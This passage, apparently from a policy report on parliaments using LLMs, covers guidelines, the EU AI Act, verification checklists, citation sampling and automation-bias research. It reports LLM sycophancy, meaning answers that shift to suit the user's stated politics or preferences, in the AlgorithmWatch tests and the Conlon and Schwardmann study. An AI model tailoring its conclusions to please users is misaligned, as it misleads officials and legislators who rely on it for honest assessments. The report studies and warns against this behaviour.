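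AGI's *Metsola mette in guardia gli eurodeputati* (2026) reported that the Parliament's President, Roberta Metsola, warned members in early November against relying too much on AI. She argued that drafting an amendment with AI cannot replace a constructive exchange with a colleague, and that responsibility stays with the people voters elected. At the same event, Chiocchetti said that a member had asked an AI tool for legal advice and received a wrong answer, and that "our lawyers took two days just to prove that ChatGPT was wrong."

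The answer saved the member a little time but took the legal service two days to disprove. If each of the Parliament's 720 members sent the service one such answer a year, disproving them would take 1,440 working days, or roughly the full-time work of seven lawyers.

Under the planned guidelines, as Chiocchetti summarised them, members should be open about their use of AI, never put sensitive material into a public tool, and verify everything before they send it out. The Parliament had not adopted the guidelines by 5 November 2026, when AGI reported his promise to submit them to its leadership "very soon".

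The third rule assigns the checking to the right office, but it might not have helped in the case he described, because a member who needs legal advice usually cannot tell whether the answer is correct. The French advice to avoid AI when one cannot evaluate the result fits that case better, since a member who followed it would have gone to the lawyers first.

The guidelines may not bind members. According to the Irish site TechCentral.ie, binding rules may require a change to the Parliament's Rules of Procedure, which its Committee on Constitutional Affairs would have to consider. In November, members adopted a resolution, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions, that AI in the EU institutions should remain under human oversight and not replace political responsibility (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). Such a resolution states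 a position but does not oblige any member to disclose anything.

There is a reasonable argument for treating officials and members differently. An official writes on behalf of the institution and has a manager who can correct the text, while a member speaks for herself and answers to voters. The argument is more convincing for speeches than for amendments, because an amendment that cites an invented law takes up the time of translators, clerks and lawyers long before any voter hears of it.

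The data rule will still be necessary with the Parliament's planned AI platform, EPGenAI Hub. According to tportal, users of the version that Politico saw could choose between models on the Parliament's own infrastructure and more advanced ones on outside servers, so they would have to know which to use for a confidential draft.

Italy's Chamber of Deputies has drafted a much fuller text for its members. A committee began examining the 33-page draft on 30 July 2026 and planned to adopt it in September, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content*. The draft's rules on verification and confidential data resemble those planned in Brussels, and it gives examples of mistakes, such as citing court decisions that do not exist. Its rules are recommendations, and it lists the freedom of members' mandate among its principles.

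### A committee briefing under the CRAFT principles

All these rules leave much to the judgement of the person doing the work. Fourie and colleagues offer five principles to guide that judgement, and their initials spell CRAFT:

- Control: people decide what the LLM will do, choose the tool and the data deliberately, and remain able to do the work without it.
- Rigour: they treat every output as unverified until they have checked it against original sources and, where necessary, consulted a specialist.
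- Accountability: a named person answers for each decision to which the LLM contributed.
- Fairness: people look for groups and views that the LLM has left out or misrepresented, and fill the gaps from other sources.
- Transparency: they state where and how they used the LLM, in more detail if it contributed to the substance and not just the wording.

Suppose a clerk has a week to prepare a committee briefing on a bill that would let councils close rural bus routes. The committee has received 300 submissions.

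She begins with collection. Under the principle of control, she has the LLM search for studies and sort the submissions, but leaves the choice of witnesses to members. The submissions contain home addresses, so she uses a system on the parliament's own servers. She also searches the library catalogue herself, which keeps her in practice and may turn up studies that the LLM missed. People who depend on the bus but don't use the internet may have sent few submissions, so even a perfect summary of the 300 could miss their views. For fairness, she asks the transport ministry for its passenger survey.

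The next step is interpretation, in which the LLM compares the bill with the existing transport act. According to its output, councils must already consult residents before they close a route. Someone must check this by reading that section in the current version of the act. The clerk is not a lawyer, so she asks a legal drafter to do it, and he becomes answerable for the comparison.

The LLM's synthesis counts 240 submissions opposing the bill. If 200 of them are copies of one campaign letter, the count is correct, but the committee may think it has heard many more separate arguments than it has. The only submission from an association of wheelchair users may also be hidden in a category called "other concerns". Fairness requires the clerk to look for such cases, but the principles do not specify how many of the 300 submissions she should reread.

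The LLM then writes a first draft, which she corrects. A proportionate note on the cover could read: "An AI system sorted the submissions and drafted pages 2 to 4. Anna Novak checked the sorting against the submissions. Peter Lind checked the legal comparison." If the LLM had only corrected her spelling, a much shorter note, or none, would be enough.

The principles are useful here because each one points the clerk to a decision she might otherwise have left to the software. They do not specify how much checking is enough, or what she should drop if she runs out of time that week. Fourie and colleagues argue that accountability is possible only where control and rigour are already in place. A clerk who receives a finished briefing an hour before the meeting cannot meaningfully answer for it, and putting her name on it would only make her a scapegoat. They also argue that transparency supports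 a policy's legitimacy only where people have applied the other four principles, so disclosing the use of AI does not excuse a failure to check the text. Fourie and colleagues report no trial of whether offices that follow CRAFT make fewer errors.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Legislatures in the European Union also have to consider the AI Act, although it requires less of them than its wording on human oversight might suggest. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary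 competence, training, authority and support.

Annex III of the Act lists the main high-risk uses, which include helping judges research and interpret facts and law but not helping legislators draft. A tool for comparing statutes can therefore be high-risk when its developer intends it for courts, but fall outside Article 14 when a parliament uses it to prepare a bill. A parliament may still use other systems that are on the list, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

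A legislature can still test its own arrangements against Article 14. For example, if a committee's only account of the evidence is an AI summary that arrives ten minutes before the meeting, members can't realistically disregard it, even though they are allowed to.

Article 4, on AI literacy, is more relevant to drafting tools because it was never limited to high-risk systems. In its original form, which applied from February 2025, it required organisations that develop or use AI to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff and others operating the systems on their behalf had sufficient AI literacy. The Act's definition of a user organisation includes public authorities and other bodies, so it probably covers a parliamentary administration that gives its staff an AI assistant. The Dutch Senate told COSAC that the literacy requirements had partly inspired a pilot project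 in which nearly half of its employees tried AI tools. It is less clear that the duty extends to members, who do not use AI on the administration's behalf.

The Omnibus negotiations reopened this article. The European Commission had proposed replacing the duty on organisations with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament voted to keep a duty on providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, but only to take steps to help improve literacy, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Running a course would count as such a step, whereas under the original wording an organisation that ran one could still fall short if it could have done more to bring staff to a sufficient level.

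According to Digital Policy Alert, the Parliament passed the final regulation on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June. A parliament's lawyers should work from the text in force since 27 July, because older guidance quotes the original duty. Neither the original article nor the March proposal specified how many hours of training people need or what errors they should be able to catch, so a legislature has to set those standards itself.

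### Disclosure and the ghostwriting objection

A disclosure rule has to specify who should be told about the use of AI. Under the French charter, staff tell members, who can then ask questions before they rely on a note. Under the Italian draft, members would disclose AI use when it significantly affected material for the outside world. European Parliament staff label everything they produce with AI's help. This last rule is the simplest to follow, but readers learn little from a label that appears both on a text whose spelling AI corrected and on a legal analysis an LLM wrote.

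Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required disclosure when AI-generated text informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A chamber that checks its publications therefore probably has no legal duty to label them.

One reason to choose it is public trust. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people surveyed by the TrustTracker research team in the UK and Japan were open to MPs using AI as a tool but deeply resistant to handing democratic decisions to it. Speeches are hard to classify in these terms, because an LLM can help write a speech, but a member also uses it to give her reasons for a decision. Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative MP, criticised colleagues for drafting speeches with ChatGPT and warned them not to outsource their judgement. Barry Andrews, an Irish member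 of the European Parliament, told Politico that he understood why busy colleagues used AI for speeches, questions and amendments, but that he considered these the core democratic tasks for which voters had elected them. He has proposed guidelines to restrict such use, according to The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEP proposes AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026).

Politicians have long delivered speeches that other people wrote, and hardly anyone expects them to name the author. By this argument, a legislator who reads out an LLM's text is doing nothing new, and she answers for every word in either case. Fourie and colleagues agree that undisclosed use is not plagiarism, because plagiarism means taking another person's work and an LLM is not a person. They argue for disclosure on grounds of legitimacy, because people affected by a policy should be able to understand how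 policymakers drafted it.

The comparison with ghostwriters also leaves out that a good aide knows the member's record, can object to a weak argument, and may lose her job if she invents a source. Even if the member has barely thought about the subject, someone in the office has. With an LLM, a member can deliver a speech without anyone having considered whether it is true.

This is a stronger argument for checking AI output than for disclosing its use. If an aide drafts a speech with an LLM, verifies the facts and rewrites the reasoning, she has done what speechwriters have always done. French interviewers found that offices tolerate AI for batches of standard emails but systematically reread and rewrite speeches to keep the deputy's own style. A chamber would also struggle to justify making members declare their use of ChatGPT while letting them table a lobbyist's amendment without disclosing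 its source.

Disclosing AI use to the public is politically risky, so people will often avoid it. One person told the French interviewers that there would be "great difficulties" if citizens learned that an AI was handling their requests. Suvanto and colleagues found no disclosures in the British and Swedish texts they searched. A note to the next person who works on a document is much less risky and more useful for catching errors. A legislature could therefore begin by requiring staff to tell that person what the LLM contributed and what they have already checked.

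## Checking an AI output step by step

A rule that a person must verify AI-assisted work does not explain how to do it. The checklists in the IPU's *Introducing AI applications* tell parliaments to teach staff to evaluate AI-generated content critically, but include no procedure for evaluating it. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Germany and Switzerland, found the same gap in guidance for government officials. Its *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* reports that the UK's AI Playbook instructs officials to review and validate AI outputs but assumes that they can identify what the AI contributed.

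A committee researcher or a member's aide could follow these six steps, which are a proposal and not a tested protocol:

| Step | Error it catches | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that each cited law, case, study and figure exists | Fabrication | The official register, journal or dataset has no such entry |
| 2. Confirm that the source says what the output claims | Misreading, an outdated version, a wrong unit or population | The passage is missing, says less than the output or contradicts it |
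| 3. Look for what is missing | Omission | The original documents contain an important point that the output lacks |
| 4. Examine the framing of the question and the options | A conclusion that depends on the user's wording | A neutral or reversed question produces a different conclusion |
| 5. Decide what needs a specialist | Errors that the reviewer lacks the knowledge to see | The reviewer can't say what would make the claim wrong |
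| 6. Record who checked what | Checks that each person left to someone else | Nobody can name the person who opened the source |

The table lists specific errors because general warnings seem to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people use AI answers. In one, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. None of the participants were legislative staff, so these results support the table only indirectly.

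### Whether the source exists

The reviewer marks every law, court case, study and figure in the output. She then looks each one up where it would have to appear if it were real, such as the official database of statutes, the court's register, the journal's table of contents or the statistics office's website. She checks that the author, title, year and journal all match, because an LLM can attribute an invented article to a real researcher. If a link is dead, she searches further, since the page may have moved. Another AI tool can't replace these checks, because AI tools confirmed some of the false references in the Australian submissions.

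Several people had handled South Africa's draft AI policy, since withdrawn, before anyone noticed its false references. The cabinet approved the draft for public comment on 25 March 2026, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* reported that at least six of the 67 references were fabricated. According to TechCentral, the editors of three real journals confirmed to the news site News24 that their journals had never published the articles credited to them. A reviewer who checked only that the journals existed would have missed these false references.

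The minister told parliament that the department learned of the problem from News24's report and that the people who drafted the policy had not disclosed their use of AI, according to iAfrica's *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé*. Because of the error, the department recruited seven unpaid experts to review the draft and authenticate every reference, and it planned to open a new public consultation in January 2027, nine months after the first, according to The Citizen's *AI policy collapse forces reset*.

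The experts' mandate includes recommending credible sources to replace the fictitious ones. This is risky because someone who looks for a study to fit an existing sentence will often find one, even if most of the evidence points the other way. When a source is invented, the reviewer should delete the sentence that relied on it. She can restore it if a fresh search of the evidence supports it.

### Whether the source supports the claim

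Once the reviewer knows that a source exists, she opens it, finds the relevant passage and reads enough around it to see any conditions or exceptions. For a statute, she confirms that she has the version in force and reads the definitions. For a figure, she checks the year, the unit and the group of people it describes. A statement that bus use fell by 18 per cent is wrong if the survey found that drop only on weekday evenings.

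She can make this faster by asking the LLM at the start to give a page or section number for every claim. The LLM may invent these too, but she will notice when she turns to the page. Asking it to explain its answer is less useful. In a controlled experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on incorrect ones.

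In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services changed its rules for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, and two county governments and several other organisations sued. In his *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the federal judge Christopher Cooper temporarily barred the department from implementing the new policy. He wrote that some of the research cited in its grant notices seemed not to exist or not to support the department's claims, as The New Republic reported in *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies*.

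The notices cited seven articles. Two appeared to be invented, and three others were not in the journals credited with them, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026). 24sata's *Nova sramota Kennedyjeva ministarstva* explains that those three were real papers. A reviewer can correct a journal's name in a minute. A correctly cited article that does not support the claim is more dangerous, because checking its author, title and journal will not reveal the error.

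Cooper called such errors a hallmark of AI-generated citations, but 24sata points out that he did not find that the department had used AI. The reviewer should check the citations in the same way whether a person or AI produced them.

The false citations weakened the department's case, and Cooper also found that the department had offered no explanation or evidence for requiring all programmes to promote abstinence alone. The department had cancelled 53 of 66 active grants, and the judge did not reinstate the roughly $67 million involved, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Blocks Trump and RFK Effort to Get More Teens Pregnant*.

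### What is missing

A reviewer can find a fabricated study by looking up the title cited in the output. To find an omission, she has to start with the original documents and check the output against them, because an omission gives her nothing to look up.

It helps to list what the output should cover before reading it. For the bill on rural bus routes, the clerk might list the people who would lose a service, the councils that would save money, the strongest argument on each side and any recent change to the transport act. She then looks for each item in the briefing. If she reads the briefing first, she is likely to list what it already contains.

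For a summary of submissions, the clerk should also read some of the originals and check that the summary includes their main points. Random selection is a poor way to find a minority view because few submissions contain it. Suppose six of the 300 submissions on the bus bill warn that patients will miss hospital appointments, and the LLM's summary omits this. If the clerk reads 15 submissions at random, she has about a 27 per cent chance of reading any of the six. She will do better to choose submissions from people whose circumstances differ most from the majority's, such as hospitals, disability groups and school transport companies.

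Even after checking a summary, a reviewer may disagree with a colleague about whether an omission matters. A two-page summary of 300 submissions has to leave out nearly everything, and there is no list of the points it should have kept. A committee can reduce such disputes by deciding in advance what every summary must include, for example each argument made by an organisation that represents the people affected.

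### How the prompt shapes the answer

Framing is even harder to check, because every sentence in an answer can be accurate while the whole favours one side. An LLM's answer depends on the prompt, the text the user enters. Models can also be sycophantic, adjusting their answers to preferences the user states or implies. An aide who shares those preferences will probably see little reason to question such an answer.

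AlgorithmWatch tested how LLMs respond to prompts that officials might write. In one prompt, a policy analyst preparing for a hearing of the German parliament's committee on digital affairs asked for replies to two emails. In the first, the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, supported strong regulation of AI. In the second, the office of Friedrich Merz, a centre-right politician, expressed concern that sweeping regulation would burden companies. Both offices wanted to be "evidence-based" and asked which position the evidence most strongly supported.

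The LLM's reply to Esken's office was that the evidence better supported strong regulation. Its reply to Merz's office was that the evidence better supported caution about regulation. Both replies were stated with medium confidence. Fact-checking either reply alone would not have revealed the inconsistency, because each could cite real studies, so someone had to compare the two.

AlgorithmWatch presents this as the effect of changing the politician. But the emails also expressed opposite concerns, and the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, so the example cannot show how much the names alone mattered. The risk for an aide is much the same, since a prompt from a real office may well contain both a name and an opinion. AlgorithmWatch adds that similar changes sometimes had no effect, and that the chatbot sometimes detected that the user wanted support for a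 particular view.

In another test, the researchers asked the LLM to rate an argument for nuclear power and changed only its source. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when they attributed it to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, but 0.58 when they attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation. The LLM's reasoning was that the foundation had consistently opposed nuclear power and was therefore unlikely to have made the argument. It was reasonable to doubt the attribution, but the task was to rate the strength of the argument, which had not changed. Many people would find an argument more convincing if it came from a former opponent, so a user would be unlikely to expect the lower rating.

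AlgorithmWatch describes these small tests as preliminary, and they can't be used to estimate how often such reversals happen. They do show that an answer can change in a way the user would not predict. AlgorithmWatch therefore supports the advice in German federal guidelines that officials should try several prompts for the same task.

An aide can run these checks in a few minutes. She removes the member's name, party and opinion from the prompt and asks again in a new conversation. Next she reverses the question, asking for evidence that a bill would fail instead of evidence that it would work. She also asks which options the question left out. For example, "Should councils close rural bus routes or raise fares?" leaves out smaller buses, subsidies and shared taxis.

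If the conclusion changes, she should go back to the studies rather than pick the answer she prefers. If it stays the same, that is only weak evidence that it is correct, because one model can repeat the same mistake under every prompt. AlgorithmWatch also warns that several officials who use similar prompts can receive similar answers and mistake them for independent agreement.

Arguing for a position is part of a legislator's work, so an aide may legitimately ask an LLM for the best case against a bill. It is a mistake, though, to pass the result to the legislator as an assessment of the evidence. A simple heading such as "Arguments against the bill" prevents this mistake.

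### When to ask a specialist

A reviewer can confirm that a section of an act exists and contains the quoted words without knowing how courts have interpreted it. She should therefore ask what would make the claim wrong and, if she doesn't know, consult someone who does. Asking the European Parliament's lawyers at the start would have taken less time than the two days they spent disproving the wrong legal answer.

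Some kinds of bill may also need a specialist more than others. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested six LLMs on 15 real legislative proposals from Romania. The proposals covered labour law, criminal law and administrative procedure, and each had an official memorandum explaining the reasons for it. The researchers gave the models a structured description of each proposal and asked them to write the most likely memorandum. Every model did this five times for each proposal, which produced 450 texts. An LLM acting as a judge then compared each text with the official memorandum and scored it from 1 to 5. These are the average scores:

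| Model | Overall closeness | Coverage of the arguments | Agreement on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The models did best on proposals that implemented EU directives or amended procedures, with an average closeness of 4.53. These proposals follow familiar templates, so their justifications are easy to predict. The models did worse on politically unusual proposals. One that reserved money for a specific religious institution averaged 3.93. For such proposals, the models wrote plausible general reasons instead of the actual ones, a behavior the researchers call confabulation.

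Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap between its scores for arguments and for facts. Lucau and Voicu report that it identified the right kinds of argument but filled them with details such as fabricated article numbers and incorrect dates. They call this a "competence trap", because a well-organised text with the right terminology discourages readers from looking for errors. They did not test this on readers, but recommend testing it with legislative staff.

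Lucau and Voicu conclude that confabulation, which varies with the task, is a greater risk to legislators than a stable ideological lean. Their results support the claim about confabulation better than the claim about ideological lean. They measured how closely the texts matched official memoranda but did not measure their political lean, so they cannot rank the two risks. AlgorithmWatch's regulation example partly fits their view, since the LLM's conclusion changed with the prompt and did not stay on one side, but a single example cannot settle the matter either.

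The scores are also uncertain. The judge never gave less than 3 and tended to give longer texts higher scores. The three leading models wrote roughly twice as much as the others, so some of their advantage may come from length. Newer models have replaced several of those tested. The task was also harder than most real ones, because an aide would normally have the official memorandum and not need an LLM to guess the reasons for a bill.

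Whether a bill is familiar or unusual is still a sensible guide to where to spend a specialist's time. A researcher can probably check an LLM's account of why a routine directive needs a national law by reading the directive. But if the LLM explains why a government wants to fund a particular institution, someone who has followed the politics should read it.

### Recording who checked what

With a record, the office can tell whether anyone checked the output and can trace an error later. AlgorithmWatch proposes that officials also show how they challenged or accepted the AI's choices.

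The record should state what the checker found and not only that she looked. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between attempting a check and succeeding at it, and a tick in a box does not separate the two. For the bus briefing, three entries might read:

- "Section 12 requires councils to consult residents before closing a route." Peter Lind read the current version. It applies only to permanent closures. Corrected.
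- "Passenger numbers fell by 18 per cent." Anna Novak opened the ministry's survey. The figure covers weekday evenings only. Corrected.
- "A 2023 study found that closures raise unemployment." Anna Novak searched the journal and the library catalogue and found no such article. Deleted, together with the recommendation that relied on it.

The office should keep the main prompt with these notes, because a later reader can't judge the framing without it. The risk in a private draft or a reworded notice is too low to justify even this much paperwork.

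People may also disagree about which AI uses to record. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often used chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his official prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. A rule that covers only "official use" could leave out the conversations in which someone decides which options to consider. A parliamentary office could instead record any AI output that shaped a recommendation, even if the recommendation uses none of its wording.

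### How many citations to check

Full checking takes time, so a busy researcher may prefer to check a sample. Suppose an LLM has saved her three hours by writing a briefing with 40 citations, each of which takes four minutes to check. Two of the citations are false, but she doesn't know this.

If she checks ten at random, 30 remain unchecked. The probability that the first false citation is among those 30 is 30/40. If it is, the probability that the other one is also there is 29/39. She therefore finds at least one with a probability of

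1 − (30 × 29) / (40 × 39) = 44 per cent

The same calculation gives the results for larger samples:

| Citations checked | Chance of finding at least one false citation | Chance of finding both | Time spent checking | Time still saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 6% | 40 min | 2 h 20 min |
| 20 | 76% | 24% | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 40 min |
| 31 | 95% | 60% | 2 h 4 min | 56 min |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 2 h 40 min | 20 min |

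Checking a small sample of citations can give the researcher a reason to reject a briefing, but it can't establish that the briefing is sound. If she checks ten, she will find nothing wrong 56 per cent of the time, even though the briefing contains two false citations. She would then send it to the committee with more confidence than before. If she does find a false citation, she has to check the rest, because the other one is probably among them.

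The assumed error rate of 5 per cent is realistic for a faulty document. Researchers at a German university found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency were incorrect, or 5.3 per cent, according to iAfrica. Sampling works better when errors are more common. Checking ten of the South African policy's 67 references at random would have had a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six fabrications. Five of the seven articles cited in the American grant notices were not at the cited location, so checking two at random would have had a 95 per cent chance of revealing a problem.

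The table also assumes that the researcher recognises every false citation she checks, and it includes no time for finding omissions or testing the framing. Those two tasks would probably use up the remaining 20 minutes. Even without them, she would lose time overall if each citation took more than four and a half minutes to check. An office that already has a second person check every citation in human-written briefings would do better, because it would be doing most of this work anyway.

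AI saves the most time where checking an output is much quicker than producing it. Rereading a notice that an LLM has reworded takes a minute or two, and the author already knows what it should say. An LLM can also suggest studies to a researcher who would read each of them anyway. The saving is much smaller when an LLM writes a whole briefing full of claims that are new to everyone in the office.

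A text needs a full check if it goes to a committee, changes the law or appears under the institution's name, because a few false references can discredit the whole document, as they did in South Africa. Sampling is reasonable for internal notes and for estimating a tool's error rate across many documents. If the researcher does not have the 2 hours and 40 minutes for a full check before the committee meets, she can shorten the briefing, for example to fifteen citations, which take an hour to check in full.

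## Arranging the work so that reviewers do not simply accept the output

A clerk who knows how to check a briefing may still skip steps when she is busy, especially if the last twenty briefings contained no errors. Whoever organises the checking therefore has to consider her workload as well as her knowledge, whether she sees the AI's answer before forming her own, and whether anyone reads the text after her.

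### How automation bias works

Psychologists studied this problem long before LLMs existed. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on people who work with automated systems. They tried to explain complacency, which means watching a system less closely than it needs, and automation bias, which means following a system's advice without looking for evidence. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in both.

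People become complacent about an automated task when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. A clerk who checks an AI summary while answering calls from members' offices will probably focus on the calls, because callers complain if nobody answers and the summary already looks finished.

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. A clerk makes an error of commission if she repeats an LLM's false statement that councils must consult residents before every route closure. She makes an error of omission if the LLM's summary does not mention the patients who would miss hospital appointments and she therefore overlooks them.

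Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. These findings seriously challenge the view that trained people make AI safe to use. But their review appeared twelve years before ChatGPT, and much of the research on automation bias comes from aviation and healthcare. A clerk can reread a paragraph and look up its source, whereas a pilot often has no time to check what an automated system reports.

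Reviewers' trust also grows with every correct output. If each citation takes four minutes to check and one in 20 is false, a reviewer finds an error every 80 minutes on average. If one in 200 is false, she finds one about every 13 hours, and she may well stop looking before then. Reviewers can therefore be more likely to miss an error when errors are rare.

A more accurate AI system can lead to more published errors if people check its output less carefully. Suppose an office handles 1,000 factual claims from an LLM, of which 50 are false, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the false ones. Ten errors get through. A new model then halves the number of false claims to 25, but the reviewers relax and catch only half of them, so 12 or 13 get through. If the new model made only five errors, at most five could get through even without any checking. The catch rates are invented, but the example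 suggests that an office should be especially careful about relaxing its checks after a modest improvement.

### Civil servants and automated scores

One explanation for automation bias is that people consider machines superior to human judgement. If so, they should follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested this prediction in three experiments in the Netherlands.

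Participants imagined that they sat on a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from the personnel department and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores had proved 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe. These are the shares who followed the score and dismissed the teacher with the lowest one:

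| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens were small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than they followed the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no automation bias in any of the experiments.

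They were testing for extra deference to a machine, though, not for failure to check. The written evaluation that contradicted the score appeared beside it in the table, so nobody had to search for it. A clerk who reads an AI briefing sees no contradiction until she opens the source. The task also had no correct answer, so someone who ignored a score with a stated accuracy of 95 per cent may have been thinking independently or rejecting good advice.

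The civil servants took part in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials had wrongly accused families, many with dual nationality, of fraud. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The scandal may have made participants who knew that public bodies used algorithms wary of any algorithm, including one with a good record. Among the 498 who had not known this, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance.

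Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. In the second experiment, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname for some participants and a Dutch one for others. Participants dismissed her in 12.3 per cent of cases when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6 per cent when she had the Dutch one. They showed no sign of being more selective in following an algorithm's advice than in following consultants' advice.

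This is fairly weak evidence of selective adherence. If the name made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in the expected direction about 4 per cent of the time, and in either direction about 8 per cent of the time. The pattern reversed among the civil servants, of whom 5.0 per cent dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3 per cent dismissed the one with the Dutch name. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more aware of discrimination.

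In a member's office, the beliefs most likely to have this effect are political. An aide who is sure that a policy has failed may accept an invented study that supports her view and check every footnote in one that contradicts it. The experiments did not test party loyalty, but the office can still take the simple precaution of deciding how much checking a document needs before anyone reads it, and applying the same standard to claims on both sides.

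### Whether AI advice hardens opinions

Sycophantic LLMs could make this worse by hardening users' existing opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, including forecasting the stock market, sharing money and supporting public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot, others to a version instructed to be more sycophantic, and the rest to neither. Finally, everyone made a decision.

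The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. It still moved the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not detectably drive people apart compared with no chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent expected such conversations to push people further in the direction they already leaned.

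Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot gave people enough new information to outweigh its flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. This is good evidence against the fear that consulting an LLM will usually make an aide's opinion more extreme.

An aide's willingness to change her mind after a conversation with an LLM is not evidence that she will check what it tells her, because people can be persuaded by false arguments as well as true ones. The study's participants also became more confident, whether or not the task had a correct answer, so an aide's confidence after such a conversation is weak evidence that she has verified anything. A legislator may also behave differently from these participants, because she has often committed herself to a position in public and may suffer politically for changing it.

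### Two rates of reliance

To judge whether reviewers rely on AI too much or too little, an organiser needs to know what they do when they disagree with it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a study of 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. The physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer given by CORA, an LLM system with retrieval, and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

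Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected nearly five wrong answers for every right answer they changed to a wrong one. The study had no comparison group that thought again unaided or consulted a textbook, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the question.

Chanda and colleagues then calculated two rates:

- The adoption rate covers cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
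- The resistance rate covers cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.

Someone who accepted everything would have an adoption rate of 100 per cent and a resistance rate of zero. The physicians had an adoption rate of 64.3 per cent (110 of 171 cases) and a resistance rate of 64.6 per cent (31 of 48), so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But the same figures imply that CORA alone was right 87.5 per cent of the time, and that the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer.

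A hypothetical parliamentary analyst shows how this can happen. She answers 100 questions about existing law and gets 70 right. The AI is right on 20 of the 30 questions that she gets wrong, and wrong on 10 of the 70 that she gets right. Alone, it therefore scores 80. If *a* is her adoption rate and *r* her resistance rate, her final score is

70 + 20*a* − 10(1 − *r*)

The second term counts the errors that she corrects with the AI's help, and the third counts the right answers that she gives up.

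| What the analyst does | Adoption | Resistance | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Judges about as well as the physicians | 65% | 65% | 79.5 |
| Resists more of the wrong advice | 65% | 90% | 82 |
| Resists it, but also becomes suspicious of right advice | 40% | 90% | 77 |
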